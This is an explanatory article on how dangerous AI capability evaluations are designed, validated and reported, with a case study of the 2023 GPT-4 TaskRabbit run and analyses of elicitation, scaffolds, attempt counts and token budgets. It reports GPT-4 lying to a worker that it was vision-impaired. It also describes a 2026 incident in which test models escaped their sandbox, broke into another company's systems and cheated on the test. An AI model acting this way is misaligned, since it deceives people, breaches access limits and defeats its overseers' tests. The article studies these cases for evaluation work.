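# Dangerous AI capability demonstrations: what they measure and how they are reported to the public

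## What is a dangerous capability demonstration, and how does it reach the public?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that could cause serious harm, or can help a person do it. A dangerous capability demonstration is a published result, often a single striking episode, that a developer or tester offers as evidence that a model has such a capability or tends to behave dangerously. Most people learn about these results from headlines, after the results have been retold several times.

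In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno counts a skill as dangerous only if it substantially reduces one of the obstacles between someone and a plausible way of doing harm. An impressive skill may not meet this definition. For example, a model may write propaganda in bulk, but the propagandist may still lack an audience. An evaluation based on this definition has to name a harm and an actor, then compare what the actor can do with and without the model. Whether a particular test does this is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim and supports the conclusion they draw.

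### What testers look for, and who they are

Most tests cover four domains: cyberattack, biology and chemistry, autonomous action, and deception. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gave early examples in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Outside security experts tested whether GPT-4 could find weaknesses in software and write working attacks on them. It could explain some weaknesses but did poorly at writing the attacks. Testers put questions about biological, chemical and other unconventional weapons to both the model and ordinary search engines. They found that the model sometimes saved several hours of research, though many of its answers were too vague to use. In tests of autonomous action, testers check whether a model can obtain money or computing power and keep itself running without supervision. In tests of deception, they check whether it misleads the people it deals with, including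 its testers.

Those findings describe a model more than three years old. Cyber capability has improved especially fast since then. CSIS cites a UK government estimate from May 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete on their own doubles every few months.

Developers run many of these tests themselves and publish the results in a system card, a company's report on a model's tests and safety measures. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), for example, includes both the company's own evaluations and assessments by outside organisations. Governments also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, had studied more than 30 advanced systems by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Independent evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, do similar work. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists the group's pre-release risk assessment of OpenAI's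 GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR has also reviewed reports by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models.

### The vocabulary of a test

In this field, a model is a trained network that takes in text, and often images, and produces more text. The input is called a prompt. To let a model act in the world, testers add a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory and a procedure for working through a task. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* (2023), a discussion paper for that year's AI Safety Summit, stresses that a scaffold leaves the model unchanged. The model and scaffold together form an agent, a system that works towards a goal through many steps in sequence, such as browsing websites or sending email.

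Testers also set a token budget, which limits how many tokens (the fragments of words a model reads and writes) the model may use on a task, and so measures computing effort. Elicitation is everything testers do to draw out a model's best performance, including the wording of the prompt, the tools, the token budget and any fine-tuning (further training on similar tasks). A poor score can therefore come from a weak model or from weak elicitation, and a reader can't tell which from the score alone.

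Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is what it tends to do in given conditions. According to the UK government paper, an AI system that actively reduces human control would need both a disposition to do so and the capability to succeed against countermeasures. A model can also have either one without the other. A model with no bad tendencies of its own may obediently help a criminal, as CSIS points out, while another may break rules trying to be helpful.

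OpenAI disclosed an incident on July 21, 2026 in which, according to the company's preliminary account, models undergoing an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and reached the internet. They then broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The break-in is evidence of capability, and the models' use of it to cheat, against their operators' intentions, also bears on propensity.

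### Why the results matter

Developers have tied decisions to these tests. After the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, twelve companies published safety frameworks, which are policies for finding and containing catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

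In their view, the core of a good framework is an if-then rule. The company chooses a measurable sign of risk, such as a score on a hacking test, and sets a threshold for it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company's safeguards must meet a matching standard. These safeguards could include security against theft of the model, or filters and monitoring against misuse. If they fall short, the company should pause development or release until they meet the standard.

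Actual frameworks are looser than this. Stelling and colleagues scored the best one at 34% and the worst at 8%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. Laws have nonetheless begun to rely on these frameworks. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice that requires a framework. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though what counts as a violation remains unclear.

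An overstated result can lead to unnecessary restrictions on a model or delay its release, while an understated one can lead to a model being released with too few safeguards. Accurate reporting matters even more when thresholds are vague, because decisions then depend heavily on how executives and regulators interpret the evidence.

### From test run to headline

The fullest record of a test is the log of the run, which includes each prompt, command, failed attempt and human intervention. Evaluators condense that log into a technical report or system card. They tend to leave out exact prompts and unsuccessful runs, partly to save space and partly because some details could help people do harm. The company then picks out a few results for a post or press release, usually without giving the test conditions or model version. News stories add a headline and tend to put negative findings near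 the end. Politicians and columnists who cite the result often reduce it to a sentence about something "AI" did. Exaggeration can enter at any of these stages, and researchers studying medical press releases have tried to measure where it does.

### The TaskRabbit test of 2023

A test of GPT-4 shows the whole sequence. Before OpenAI released the model in March 2023, it gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC wanted to know whether GPT-4, running on a cloud server and given a little money, could earn more, set up copies of itself and avoid shutdown. The trial tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a chosen person, installing a language model on a new server, and getting help through TaskRabbit, where people hire others for odd jobs.

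Later that year, evaluators at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *The TaskRabbit example*, a six-page report on the TaskRabbit run. The obstacle in the run was a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. 2Captcha, a paid service, solves these puzzles for its customers, but opening an account requires solving one. Readers can tell from the report who supplied each step of the run.

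| Step | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| The plan of hiring a person to open a 2Captcha account | Testers, in the prompt |
| A TaskRabbit login, a fake name, an email address and a debit card with $250 | Testers, in the prompt |
| The job description, the offer of $20 and the choice of worker | Model |
| Typing, clicking and taking screenshots | Researcher, following the model's commands |
| The new 2Captcha account | TaskRabbit worker |
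| The idea of passing the login CAPTCHA to another copy of the model | Model |
| The replacement idea, that the worker could solve it | Researcher, who overwrote the model's text |
| The message asking the worker to solve it | Model |
| The decision to hide that it was a robot, and the excuse | Model |

The worker had already taken the job, opened the account and solved one CAPTCHA before asking, with a laughing emoji, whether the customer was a robot. The model then generated the reasoning "I should not reveal that I am a robot" and told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The only reasoning step in the run that ARC marks as written by a human is a different one.

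The prompt made the excuse easier to come up with, because it gave the model a false human name and told it that it could not process images. ARC also withheld the exact wording of its prompts, so outsiders cannot verify part of the record.

The worker solved a second CAPTCHA, and the model gave the worker five stars and a 10% tip. By the time the model went back to the login page, the puzzle had timed out. The researcher ended the run there, so the model never got into the account.

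This episode is good evidence for an existence claim, a claim that a model did something at least once. While pursuing a task, an early GPT-4 told a real person that it was human, and no tester is on record as suggesting that it do so. A single episode can't show how often this happens. It is also poor evidence of independent planning, because people supplied the plan and got it moving again when it stalled. The Alignment Research Center says its staff allowed such help at the time to explore abilities just beyond the reach of current models. That is reasonable as long as readers know about the help.

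In March 2023, the system card attached to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* gave readers only a few bullet points about the run, beginning with the model messaging a worker and ending with the worker providing the results. It left out the instruction to hire someone, the researcher at the keyboard, the hint and the timed-out puzzle. More information was lost at this stage than at any later one, and no journalist had yet seen the story.

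OpenAI did report the main finding, that the versions ARC tested were "ineffective" at replicating themselves, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. It also reported the limits of the tests: ARC could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and was in some cases better at solving problems. Applying "ineffective" to the released model could therefore understate its abilities. The post *ARC Evals new report* reports that the released version completed three more tasks than the early one when ARC's team tested it, although the team still thought it highly unlikely that casual users could get close to autonomous replication without fine-tuning.

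Reporters worked from the bullet points. Vice's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker By Pretending to Be ‘Vision-Impaired’ Human* gets the order of events wrong, since the worker was hired well before the model claimed to be vision-impaired. Its reporter acknowledged that some details were unclear and gave the negative finding near the end. The Telegraph's headline, preserved in the AI Incident Database, was "ChatGPT posed as blind person to pass online anti-bot test", which misidentifies an early GPT-4 as ChatGPT and implies that the ruse worked. The Independent's *‘No, I’m not a robot’* described ChatGPT's successor as tricking a worker "into thinking it is human". That is closer to the record, but the transcript shows only that the worker carried on, and someone paid for a small job may not care who the customer is.

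Michael Kan noticed the gap at the time, warning in PCMag that OpenAI had not disclosed the prompts or whether human researchers had helped. A reader reposted his story on a forum under the title *The robot apocalypse is nigh*. Futurism, unlike the alarming headlines, understated what the model had done. Its writer mistook the model's reasoning about hiding its identity, the one part of the episode that did come from the model, for an instruction from the testers.

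Commentators then attributed motives to the chatbot. A columnist in The Spectator Australia wrote that it lied "to protect itself", though nothing in the exchange threatened it. Some scholarly work has also overstated the case. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) presents it as a demonstration of the generality and agency that an artificial general intelligence should have, but one excuse is weak evidence for either. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) corrects the press on how much the researchers helped, but concludes that GPT-4 was "fully capable of getting humans to do things for it", even though the run involved one paid worker and a researcher's hint.

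Political use of the underlying research was more restrained. The UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* previewed Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's October 2023 speech on AI, including his reference to "new dangers and new fears". The discussion paper that the government published alongside the speech said that no current AI system could replicate and adapt autonomously, the capability ARC had been testing, and that recent research had found agents able to perform some of the relevant tasks.

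## When does a test result support a claim about danger?

In the TaskRabbit run, a model deceived one worker, and commentators drew conclusions from this about self-protection and general intelligence. Psychologists have argued for decades about when a test result can support a larger conclusion. They can't observe anxiety or intelligence directly, so they infer them from test answers, much as AI evaluators infer "hacking ability" from a set of exercises.

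### Three accounts of construct validity

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic account of construct validity. A construct is a quality, such as anxiety, that researchers postulate to explain how people perform on a test. In one of the paper's examples, test scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no relation.) That is enough to use the test to predict sweaty palms, but to say that the test measures anxiety, a researcher has to make further predictions and check them. For instance, high scorers should seem tense to their friends, and scores should have little to do with career plans, because otherwise the test might be measuring academic ambition.

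Cronbach and Meehl called such a web of predicted relations a nomological network. A network for hacking ability might include the predictions that models with high scores also find flaws in unfamiliar software, and that they do worse once testers repair the flaws the exercises depend on. If a prediction fails, the test, the theory or the experiment may be wrong, and the failure alone doesn't show which.

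*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) applies validity to the meaning of a score and the actions people base on it, so the same test can support some conclusions and not others. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) proposes writing down every inference and assumption between the test responses and the conclusion, then checking whether each one is plausible. More ambitious claims need more support. Kane also separates the interpretation of a score from its use. For example, a hacking score might rank models correctly and still be a poor basis for deciding which customers may have access to them.

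Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a simpler and stricter definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. The psychologist Michael McCullough defends this definition in a 2017 blog post, *The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think*, where he points out that no device can measure something that doesn't exist.

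Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that people who test language models should start from Cronbach and Meehl's nomological networks. The causal account requires a capability such as reasoning to exist inside the model, but researchers who look inside models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition. Messick's and Kane's accounts avoid this problem but give testers little help in working out what "reasoning" means. A nomological network defines a capability by relating it to particular tasks and to other capabilities. Such a network is also easier to build for AI than for people, because testers can run as many tests as they like on a model, while few human volunteers will sit dozens.

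The argument for the causal account is that test scores can correlate with the expected measures for the wrong reason. A generally capable model tends to do well at everything, so its hacking score may agree with those measures even if the test captures little that is specific to hacking. Borsboom and colleagues say researchers should examine the process that produces the score. For an AI evaluator, that means reading the logs to see how the model got its answers. In the incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, for example, the models obtained information that helped them cheat. A score earned that way would be poor evidence of skill at the exercises, even if it correlated well with other scores.

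Messick and Kane have the stronger case when people use scores to make decisions. Shepard (2016) points out that people always design a test for some purpose, and argues for organising validation research around particular uses. Developers and governments use dangerous capability evaluations to decide on releases and safeguards, so the dispute is often about whether a score justifies a decision. Freiesleben accepts that the accounts can complement one another, and that the network approach would benefit from Messick's and Kane's ideas when people consider the legal and ethical implications of scores. People already consider these implications for dangerous capabilities, so Kane's procedure is the best overall frame for evaluating them, though testers still need networks to define vague capabilities and logs to check causes.

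### How tests go wrong

One of the two classic faults Messick describes is construct underrepresentation, in which a test leaves out an important part of the capability it is meant to measure. A multiple-choice exam on software security has this fault if testers treat it as a measure of hacking ability, because the model never has to carry out an attack.

Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something other than the capability affects the score. A model may repeat a published solution to a hacking exercise that it saw during training, a problem evaluators call contamination, which makes the score too high. Another model may find the flaw but fail the exercise because the scaffold accepts commands only in an unusual format, which makes the score too low. For tests that people can practise, Cronbach and Meehl discuss a related check, which is whether coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork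 as well as the score. If only the score improves, the test is a poor measure of ability. A developer that has trained a model on exercises like those in the test could use the same check.

Even if a test has neither fault, its result may hold only under the test's conditions. External validity is the degree to which a result carries over to other settings. An attack that works on an old version of a program in a laboratory may fail against a company that has installed the update. A model that fails in a basic laboratory setup may also succeed for an attacker with better tools.

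These problems are common. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept those that introduced a relevant benchmark. Twenty-nine expert reviewers assessed these papers and found at least one weakness in almost all of them.

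| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks that had it |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| A widely accepted definition, among those that gave one | 52.2% |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Evidence that the benchmark measures what it should | 53.4% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
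| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark designers should define what they are measuring, keep unrelated skills from affecting the score, and choose tasks that represent the whole range of what is being tested. They should acknowledge the limits of any material they reuse, prepare for contamination, and use statistics to compare models. They should also analyse models' errors and explain why the benchmark is a valid measure of something that matters.

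In the review, two reviewers read the same paper in only 46 cases, and their agreement was moderate. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies publish without peer review, which include many dangerous capability evaluations. The percentages therefore show that these faults are widespread even in peer-reviewed research, but not how often they occur in system cards.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for such faults in the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models in a similar order, but many safety benchmarks did not. Correlations between benchmarks of refusal (whether a model declines harmful requests) were often close to zero or negative. By contrast, knowledge benchmarks and reasoning benchmarks agreed with each other about as well as with benchmarks of their own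 kind, so the two kinds may not measure separate abilities.

The scoring method also mattered: in a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared answer format predicted agreement better than a shared subject did. Desai and colleagues say weak agreement may simply reflect how varied safety is, and they don't want their findings used to argue against safety testing. They left out tasks that take more than one exchange with the model, so their results don't cover the long hacking exercises that developers now use.

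### Four claims of rising strength

The further a claim goes beyond what testers measured, the more evidence it needs. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Its success is reasonable evidence that it can also solve textbook linear algebra problems, but weak evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert.

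Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish things that testers can measure directly, such as accuracy on a certain type of question, from abstractions such as reasoning. If testers have directly measured what the claim is about, they mainly need to show that their tasks cover the full range of the claim and that the result holds in other settings. If the claim is about an abstraction, they also need to show that the test captures it, which requires something like a nomological network, an account of how the abstraction relates to other concepts and to things that can be observed. The distinction matters legally because the EU's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk.

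Claims about danger usually take one of four forms. Each needs a further premise, and usually the premises above it as well.

| Claim | Extra premise |
|---|---|
| The model did this here | The log is accurate, and the success did not come from leaked answers or undisclosed human help |
| It can do this kind of task | The test tasks are a fair sample of that kind, and the model also succeeds on new ones |
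| A given attacker could use it | The attacker can get the model, get past its safeguards, pay for the computing and supply whatever the testers supplied, and the real target resembles the test |
| The risk of harm has risen | Attackers would use the model, it adds to what they already have, and defenders do not gain as much from it |

A hypothetical company announces that its new model scored 80% on a set of hacking exercises, and a headline reports that AI can now break into most corporate networks. In each of the 50 exercises, testers gave the model access to a small network with a familiar type of flaw, and the model had to retrieve a hidden line of text to prove that it had broken into the right machine. No one defended the networks, so the model could set off alarms without consequence.

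The logs show that the model retrieved 40 of the hidden lines by exploiting the flaws without help. Whether this supports a claim about what the model can do depends on how broadly the claim describes the task. If the model also succeeds on new exercises that could not have been in its training data, it is fair to say that it can exploit familiar flaws in small, undefended networks. Saying that it can break into corporate networks goes too far, because a real intruder often has to avoid detection and the test left that out.

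The claim about attackers depends on the attacker and the target. A small firm with no security staff may resemble the test quite closely, so the test's lack of defenders matters less there than for a bank. The attacker would still need a way into the network, which the testers provided, and a way around the company's safeguards. Trials with human participants can test part of this.

Whether a model raises the risk depends on what attackers can already do without it. If free tools exploit the same flaws equally well, the model adds little. But a model can increase risk even if it is worse than a skilled hacker. For example, if criminals make 100 attempts a year and 10% succeed, there are 10 break-ins. If a cheap model lets them make 1,000 attempts, there will be 30 even if only 3% succeed. Defenders could reduce that number by using the same model to find and repair flaws first.

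The headline overstates the result, but it would also be wrong to dismiss the test as artificial. The 80% success rate may even underestimate what the model can do, since a larger token budget or a better scaffold might have turned some of the ten failures into successes.

### Existence claims and rate claims

"The model broke into a test network" is an existence claim, and one well-documented success is enough to establish it. Failed attempts don't refute it, though readers should know how many there were. "The model breaks into 80% of such networks" is a rate claim, which needs a count of every attempt, a fair sample of tasks and an estimate of uncertainty. For example, if a model solves 40 of 50 exercises randomly sampled from a larger pool, its true success rate could plausibly be about 67% to 89% (95% confidence interval), and another model that solved 36 might be just as good.

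The 80% score is also ambiguous. The model might solve the same 40 exercises every time and never solve the other 10, or it might have an 80% chance of solving each of the 50. Testers would have to run the exercises again to find out which.

Repeated runs matter because attackers can often try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that succeeds 2% of the time therefore has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The formula fits best where retries take little effort and go unnoticed, since a failed attack on a real company may alert its defenders.

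Bean and colleagues cite work by Phuong and colleagues, who repeated their trials and found that the highest scores came from responses the models rarely produced. The models could do the tasks but were unlikely to succeed. Reporting only the average score in such a case would understate what a patient attacker could achieve, while reporting only the best run would make the model look far more reliable than it is.

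A claim that a model cannot do something is harder to support than a claim that it can. If a model fails all 20 independent attempts at a task, a true success rate of up to about 14% is still compatible with the results at the 95% level. More attempts would narrow this range, but only for the prompts, tools and budget that the testers used.

### Do warnings have to wait?

Someone worried about AI risk might object that full validation takes too long. Evidence about real attackers can take months to gather, and cyber capabilities are improving so quickly that the model it describes may be outdated by then. A developer that waited for this evidence might not publish its warning until after an attack had happened.

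The main theorists of validity don't treat it as all or nothing. Cronbach and Meehl allow an unvalidated test to suggest ideas for other evidence to confirm, but not to be the basis for final decisions. They also point out that good measures often grow out of crude ones. People judged temperature by touch, for example, before they had thermometers. Messick accepts that some kinds of evidence may be missing because they are impossible to get, as long as the rest makes a compelling argument. Salaudeen and colleagues hold that an imperfect test can support a narrower claim. A tester who has seen a model break into one undefended network can therefore announce it straight away, adding that nobody yet knows how the model would do against defenders.

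A company does not need to show that harm is likely to justify acting early. Suppose that delaying a release would cost $1 million and prevent a possible loss of $50 million. On average, the delay is worth it if the chance of that loss is above 2%. An estimate of 5% would therefore be reason enough, with no need to exaggerate the risk.

Reassuring results need the same scrutiny as alarming ones. Cronbach and Meehl warned against basing major decisions on scores from unvalidated tests, and a company does this if it releases a model because the model failed an unvalidated hacking test. Before relying on that result, the company needs evidence that the model didn't fail because of weak elicitation, which means the testers did too little to draw out its abilities.

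## How much do prompts, tools, scaffolds and computing budgets change the result?

Testers can nearly double a model's score by working harder to draw out its abilities, a process called elicitation. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) cites a comparison in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, solved 33% of the tasks in a software engineering benchmark with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavier elicitation. Gringras and Salahshoor argue in *Frontier Lag* (2026) that a claim about capabilities that leaves out the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

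| Testers' choice | Usual effect on a capability score |
|---|---|
| Hints in the prompt, or help during the run | Raises it |
| Multiple-choice questions instead of open-ended ones | Raises it |
| Tools that suit the task | Raises it |
| A more elaborate scaffold | Anything from a large rise to a fall, depending on the model and task |
| Counting the best of many attempts | Raises it |
| A larger token budget | Raises it until the score levels off |
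| Leaving the model's refusals on | Lowers it |
| Counting prohibited shortcuts as successes | Raises it |

### Prompts and hints

A hint helps most when the hard part of a task is knowing where to look. If testers point a model at the one faulty file in a large program, they learn whether it can recognise the fault, but not whether it could have found the file. Critics and defenders of the claims about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview disagree over such hints.

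People can also help an agent during a run. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) recommend allowing this when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the skill being tested, such as a CAPTCHA. In their own trial, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. It needed one avoidable intervention, after it lost track of where it had put some login details. They want testers to record every intervention, because otherwise a headline about the run can overstate how independent the agent was.

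Prompts can lower a score by accident too. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) passed a benchmark's restrictive instructions to a scaffold that relies on the model to organise its own work. The instructions stopped the scaffold from working properly in all ten cases tried with OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied what an attacker could gain by having a model revise its prompt after failures, retrain on its successes or redesign its scaffold. With only eight hours of computing on one high-end chip, such methods raised the success rate on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40% relative to the starting rate. The exercises came from a competition for high school students and the model was a fairly small open one, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can do. But it suggests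 that a test with one fixed prompt and scaffold can considerably underestimate what an attacker could achieve with the same model.

### Answer format

Gringras gave five models 220 questions in two formats, one where the model picked an answer from a list and one where it wrote its own. On questions about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 33.7% with a list to 53.3% without one. On questions about social bias, the share of unbiased answers rose from 94.3% to 99.2%. But accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 85.4% to 76.2%.

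Safety scores differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between the multiple-choice and open-ended versions. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model in the multiple-choice version, but Claude Opus 4.6 was the least sycophantic in the open-ended one. The scoring also differed, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while another AI model judged the open-ended ones. Gringras attributes the gaps to the measurement as a whole, not to any change in how safe the models are.

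The drop on the knowledge test is probably the better guide to dangerous capabilities. A list of possible answers lets a model guess or rule out wrong answers, and real users rarely supply such a list. A model that does well on a multiple-choice biology exam may therefore do worse when a novice asks it an open question.

### Tools and scaffolds

A model that cannot run code has no way to check whether an attack works, so the right tools tend to raise scores on practical tasks. The effect of the scaffold is harder to predict.

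Starace compared three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of everyday research tasks that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In the simplest scaffold, called ReAct, the model takes an action, looks at the result and decides what to do next. The second divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, all the same model. In the third, the model writes a complete plan before it uses any tools. Five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI tried each question three times with each scaffold.

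The largest gap was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where GPT-5.5's gap was 6 points. Opus, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, gained the most on these questions, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds.

Starace got the 28-point gap by leaving out runs affected by a software fault. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. ReAct, the weakest scaffold for Opus here, also had different tools from the other two. It had a web browser, while they had a search tool and a text editor, so some of the gap may come from the tools.

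Gringras analysed 60,112 scored responses from six models and found much smaller effects on average. The models answered questions on bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal, directly and through three scaffolds. ReAct lowered the overall safety score by 0.8 points, as did a scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticised the first one's answer. The third scaffold, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. The choice of scaffold accounted for 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark.

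These averages combine opposite effects on different models. Map-reduce has the model break a question into parts, answer each part separately and combine the results. On the sycophancy questions, it lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised the score of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8 points. The parts usually left out the list of possible answers, which made multiple-choice questions more like open-ended ones. Some of the scaffold's apparent effect may therefore come from this change in format.

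Gringras tested proxies for safety. None of the four benchmarks measures hacking, weapons knowledge or any other dangerous capability, so the small average effects do not show that scaffolds matter little for those capabilities. The scaffolds also had little opportunity to help with these questions. Only about a quarter of the ReAct runs with detailed records used any tool, whereas GAIA tasks are hard to complete without tools. Hacking exercises are more like GAIA tasks in this respect.

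A more elaborate scaffold does not always improve a model's score, even on practical work. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on software tasks, the models did no better with their developers' own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, than with METR's default scaffolds. Testers have to try several scaffolds on the model they are testing, because results from another model or benchmark may not apply.

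### The number of attempts

A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Evaluators call the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts pass@k. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, it equals 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The value of *k* varies between evaluations. Wei and colleagues list 10 attempts in the joint UK and US government test of OpenAI's o1, 12 in OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, and 30 in Anthropic's for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a task with a 5% chance of success per attempt, the same model would score about 40% with 10 attempts, 46% with 12 and 79% with 30.

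The formula applies to a single task and can be badly wrong if *p* is an average over tasks of unequal difficulty. Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of attempts across 100 tasks. If it has a 2% chance on every task, it will solve about 87 of them when given 100 attempts at each. If it always solves two tasks and never solves the other 98, it will still solve only two.

On *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of auditing work, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of attempts on average. It passed at least one of eight attempts on 87% of tasks and all eight on 44%. If every task were equally difficult, the 69% average would imply more than 99.9% and about 5%, respectively. The same runs therefore yield a score of 87%, 69% or 44%, depending on whether testers count any success, the average or only perfect consistency. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) treats the strictest measure as a pessimistic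 bound on capability and a sign of how consistent an agent is.

Testers can estimate pass@k for a task from a limited number of runs. If *c* of *N* runs succeeded, the standard estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that include at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(*N* − *c*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* runs from *a*. With two successes in ten runs, the estimate for five attempts is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. If no run succeeded, the estimate is zero for every *k*, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that the true probability may still be above zero. A model that fails 100 times in a row could have a true success rate of about 3%. At that rate, an attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another 100 attempts.

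The best of many attempts is the right measure for an attacker who can recognise a success and start again after a failure. Wei and colleagues point out that hackers can often do both. Someone analysing a copy of a program on their own computer can reset it as often as they like, and usually knows at once when an attack has worked. A live system may lock an account or block an address after a few failures, and then the success rate on the first attempt matters more.

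The attempts also have to be affordable. The security company Irregular, which works with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, long hacking runs cost about $10 each on average. At a 2% success rate, each success would cost about $500, which a criminal might be willing to pay.

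Best-of-many scores mislead when the user can't tell a good answer from a bad one. A novice with 100 sets of laboratory instructions, only one of them correct, may have no practical way to identify it. Readers can also mistake these scores for typical results, so Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting success rates for a given budget or number of attempts alongside the best case.

### Token budgets

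AISI studied token budgets in detail in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They added existing AISI data from two sets of hacking tests, which together covered ten models. Every model made five attempts at each task in each condition.

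The researchers set token limits of 5 to 30 million on the five main benchmarks and 50 or 100 million on the hacking tests. When a run grew too long for a model to hold in memory, the model summarised its earlier work and continued. On the main benchmarks, it could submit up to 999 answers. It received feedback on whether each answer was correct in half of those runs, and only an acknowledgement in the other half.

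| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

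The two largest gains varied widely between models, and the mathematics result is based on only 12 problems. Scores on the software benchmarks had little room to improve because testers already run them with large budgets.

On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models levelled off within the usual budget, even though it is tiny. AISI attributes this to the lack of a way for models to check their medical advice, since extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. Repeated submissions did add 14 points, but only because the researchers counted the best answer in each run. Models sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one, and a patient would not know which to trust.

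Computing budgets made a large difference to results on hacking tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 research summary, reports these results as time horizons. A model with an 80% time horizon of two hours succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. For the most capable models, the estimated horizon rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million. Progress also appeared faster at the larger budget. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper, which would mean that the horizon doubled in about five-eighths of the time.

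The figure of 14 hours is less certain than it looks. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the longest task in the hacking suite takes 12 hours, so the estimate seems to be longer than any task in the test. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and for most tasks AISI used experts' time estimates instead of timing people.

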